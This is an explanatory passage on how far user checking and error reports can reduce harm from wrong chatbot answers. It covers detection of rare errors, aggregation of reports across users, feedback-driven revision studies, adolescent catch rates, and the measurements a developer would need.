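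No study seems to have varied how rare errors are in chatbot answers and measured how many of them people catch. There is good reason to doubt that the effect would be as large with chatbots, because Caruso and colleagues found that it was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and chatbot users seldom learn this. In experiments they cite on road hazards and blood cells, rare targets made people more reluctant to report them only when there was feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even counted more things as targets when targets were rare.

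In chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot's track record changed how much people relied on it only when they got feedback.

Feedback on whether the chatbot was right could help or hurt users' checking, depending on how often the chatbot is wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode more errors when they got feedback and pay, but about half of the chatbot's answers in that study were wrong. If a chatbot were wrong once in 50 answers, feedback would nearly always confirm its answers, which might lead people to stop checking.

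Better models may get less checking for this reason, and also because a check is worth less when an error is less likely. Even so, they can reduce the number of errors that get through. If a developer halves the error rate and every user then stops checking, more errors get through than before only if users had been catching more than half of them. Most catch rates measured so far among people trying to solve a problem are lower than that. But a developer could underestimate how many errors get through if its safety calculation combines the new, lower error rate with a catch rate that users achieved with a worse model.

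### What many users can report

User reports work differently, because one person who spots an error can protect everyone who would have seen it later. If each user who sees an error reports it with chance *p*, and users act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* users reports it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 20, this is 96%. So even users who individually miss most errors could together expose nearly all of them.

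However, 15% is an average, and some errors are much harder to spot than others. Suppose each user has a 29% chance of reporting any given error in the easier half, and a 1% chance for the harder half, which look right to almost everyone. The average is still 15%. At least one of twenty users would almost certainly report a given easy error, but there is only an 18% chance that any of them would report a given hard one. Together they would expose 59% of all errors.

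Hard errors break the assumption behind the 96% figure that users report errors independently. If 19 people have seen an error without reporting it, it is almost certainly a hard one, and the chance that the twentieth person reports it is about 1%.

Research on rare targets also gives reason for doubt. In experiments described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, searching in pairs did not help people detect more rare targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) likewise cites evidence that these misses aren't random, so averaging across people wouldn't remove them.

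False alarms add up across users as well. Suppose 20 people see each of the 1,000 answers, and each person has a 15% chance of reporting a wrong answer and a 5% chance of mistakenly reporting a right one. If they act independently, they would flag 48 of the 50 wrong answers and about 609 of the 950 right ones. Only 7% of the flagged answers would be wrong, so the developer would need a good way to separate them from the false alarms.

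Reports also come too late to help people who have already seen the error. If each person who sees an error has a probability *p* of reporting it, an average of 1 ÷ *p* people will see it up to and including the first who reports it. That is about seven people if *p* is 15%, and 100 if it is 1%. More people will see the error while the developer investigates.

### What feedback tells a model that it would otherwise miss

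When a user does report an error, the report can be very useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 500 answers to difficult questions and had a model plant errors in them by swapping a name or number, deleting a crucial detail, or reversing a cause or a logical condition. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a comment explaining how to fix the error.

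They also ran the test on 1,000 pieces of critical feedback from real conversations. The table shows how often the models fixed the problem.

| Model and type of feedback | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B (a small model), planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real user feedback | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real user feedback | 26% | 53% |

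Vague feedback helped less. In a smaller test with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 90% of them when told only that something was wrong, which is roughly the information a thumbs down gives. A developer would therefore learn more from a text box where users can describe the mistake.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better revision or call a tie. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose the corrected one in 55% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases with real feedback. It often chose changes of style over corrections of substance. A company that uses one model to check another's answers may therefore overlook errors that its users have pointed out.

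The results don't show how often users report errors. The model that made each planted error also wrote the feedback on it, so that feedback was always correct and based on full knowledge of the error. A model judged that only 48% of the real feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and the researchers used only that part. Their automatic measure of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human judgement on the real conversations, so the figures for planted errors are more reliable.

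### Can a safety argument count on users?

A developer who claims that user checking lowers risk is probably right about adults, but only in the weak sense that they catch some wrong answers. The experiments don't show that adults catch half of them in ordinary use. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who could use the whole web rejected 55% of the wrong answers but replaced only 25% with right ones.

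An average also doesn't show that some users get no protection. In the same experiment, 63 of the 199 participants opened no ordinary web pages. A user who never questions an answer faces the model's full error rate, however careful everyone else is. Developers worried about serious harm should give these users particular attention.

There isn't enough evidence to estimate a catch rate for adolescents. When ChatGPT was wrong, the Estonian pupils rejected its answer 48% of the time but gave the right answer only 15% of the time. With a catch rate of 15%, about 42 of the 50 errors in the example would remain. However, these pupils were 18 or 19, and they couldn't answer "I don't know", which the formula would have counted as a success. Teenagers surely catch some errors, but nobody has measured all three steps in pupils aged 13 to 17. Engineers don't normally count on an untested safeguard,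 so a cautious developer would set this age group's catch rate at zero and treat the model's error rate as the residual error.

The claim that reports expose errors is more convincing, at least for mistakes that many adults see and some can recognise. If a chatbot gave the wrong date for a national election, users would report it within minutes. Reports are unlikely to expose an outdated local rule that nobody questions, or an error in advice to one person.

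Pupils have one advantage as checkers, because thousands of them may ask about the same textbook topic. But most are learning it for the first time and may share the misconception behind a wrong answer. Reports from teachers could be much more useful if developers made it easy for teachers to see and flag the answers their pupils get.

### What a developer would have to measure

OpenAI has already graded real ChatGPT conversations for false claims, so it knows how to estimate *e*. To claim credit for checking, a developer would also need to find out what users did with those answers. Chat records alone can't show this, so the developer would have to follow up with users who had agreed to take part, and would need to find out:

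- how many of the wrong answers users questioned, how many of those they exposed as wrong, and what they believed or did in the end
- how many right answers they rejected, and what that cost them
- how the results differ between adults and younger and older teenagers, and between subjects
- how many wrong answers users reported, how many reports were correct, and how many more people saw each error before the developer fixed it.

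To attribute an improvement to a particular notice or button, the developer would also have to show it to only some users, chosen at random.

Such a study would have to be large, because real errors are rare. To measure a catch rate of around 30% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 320 wrong answers from different users. To find them, it would have to grade about 6,500 answers if 5% are wrong, or about 32,000 if 1% are wrong. Each age group or subject that needs its own figure would require as many again. The developer would also have to repeat the study when it releases a substantially better model, since the errors and the users' habits may have changed.
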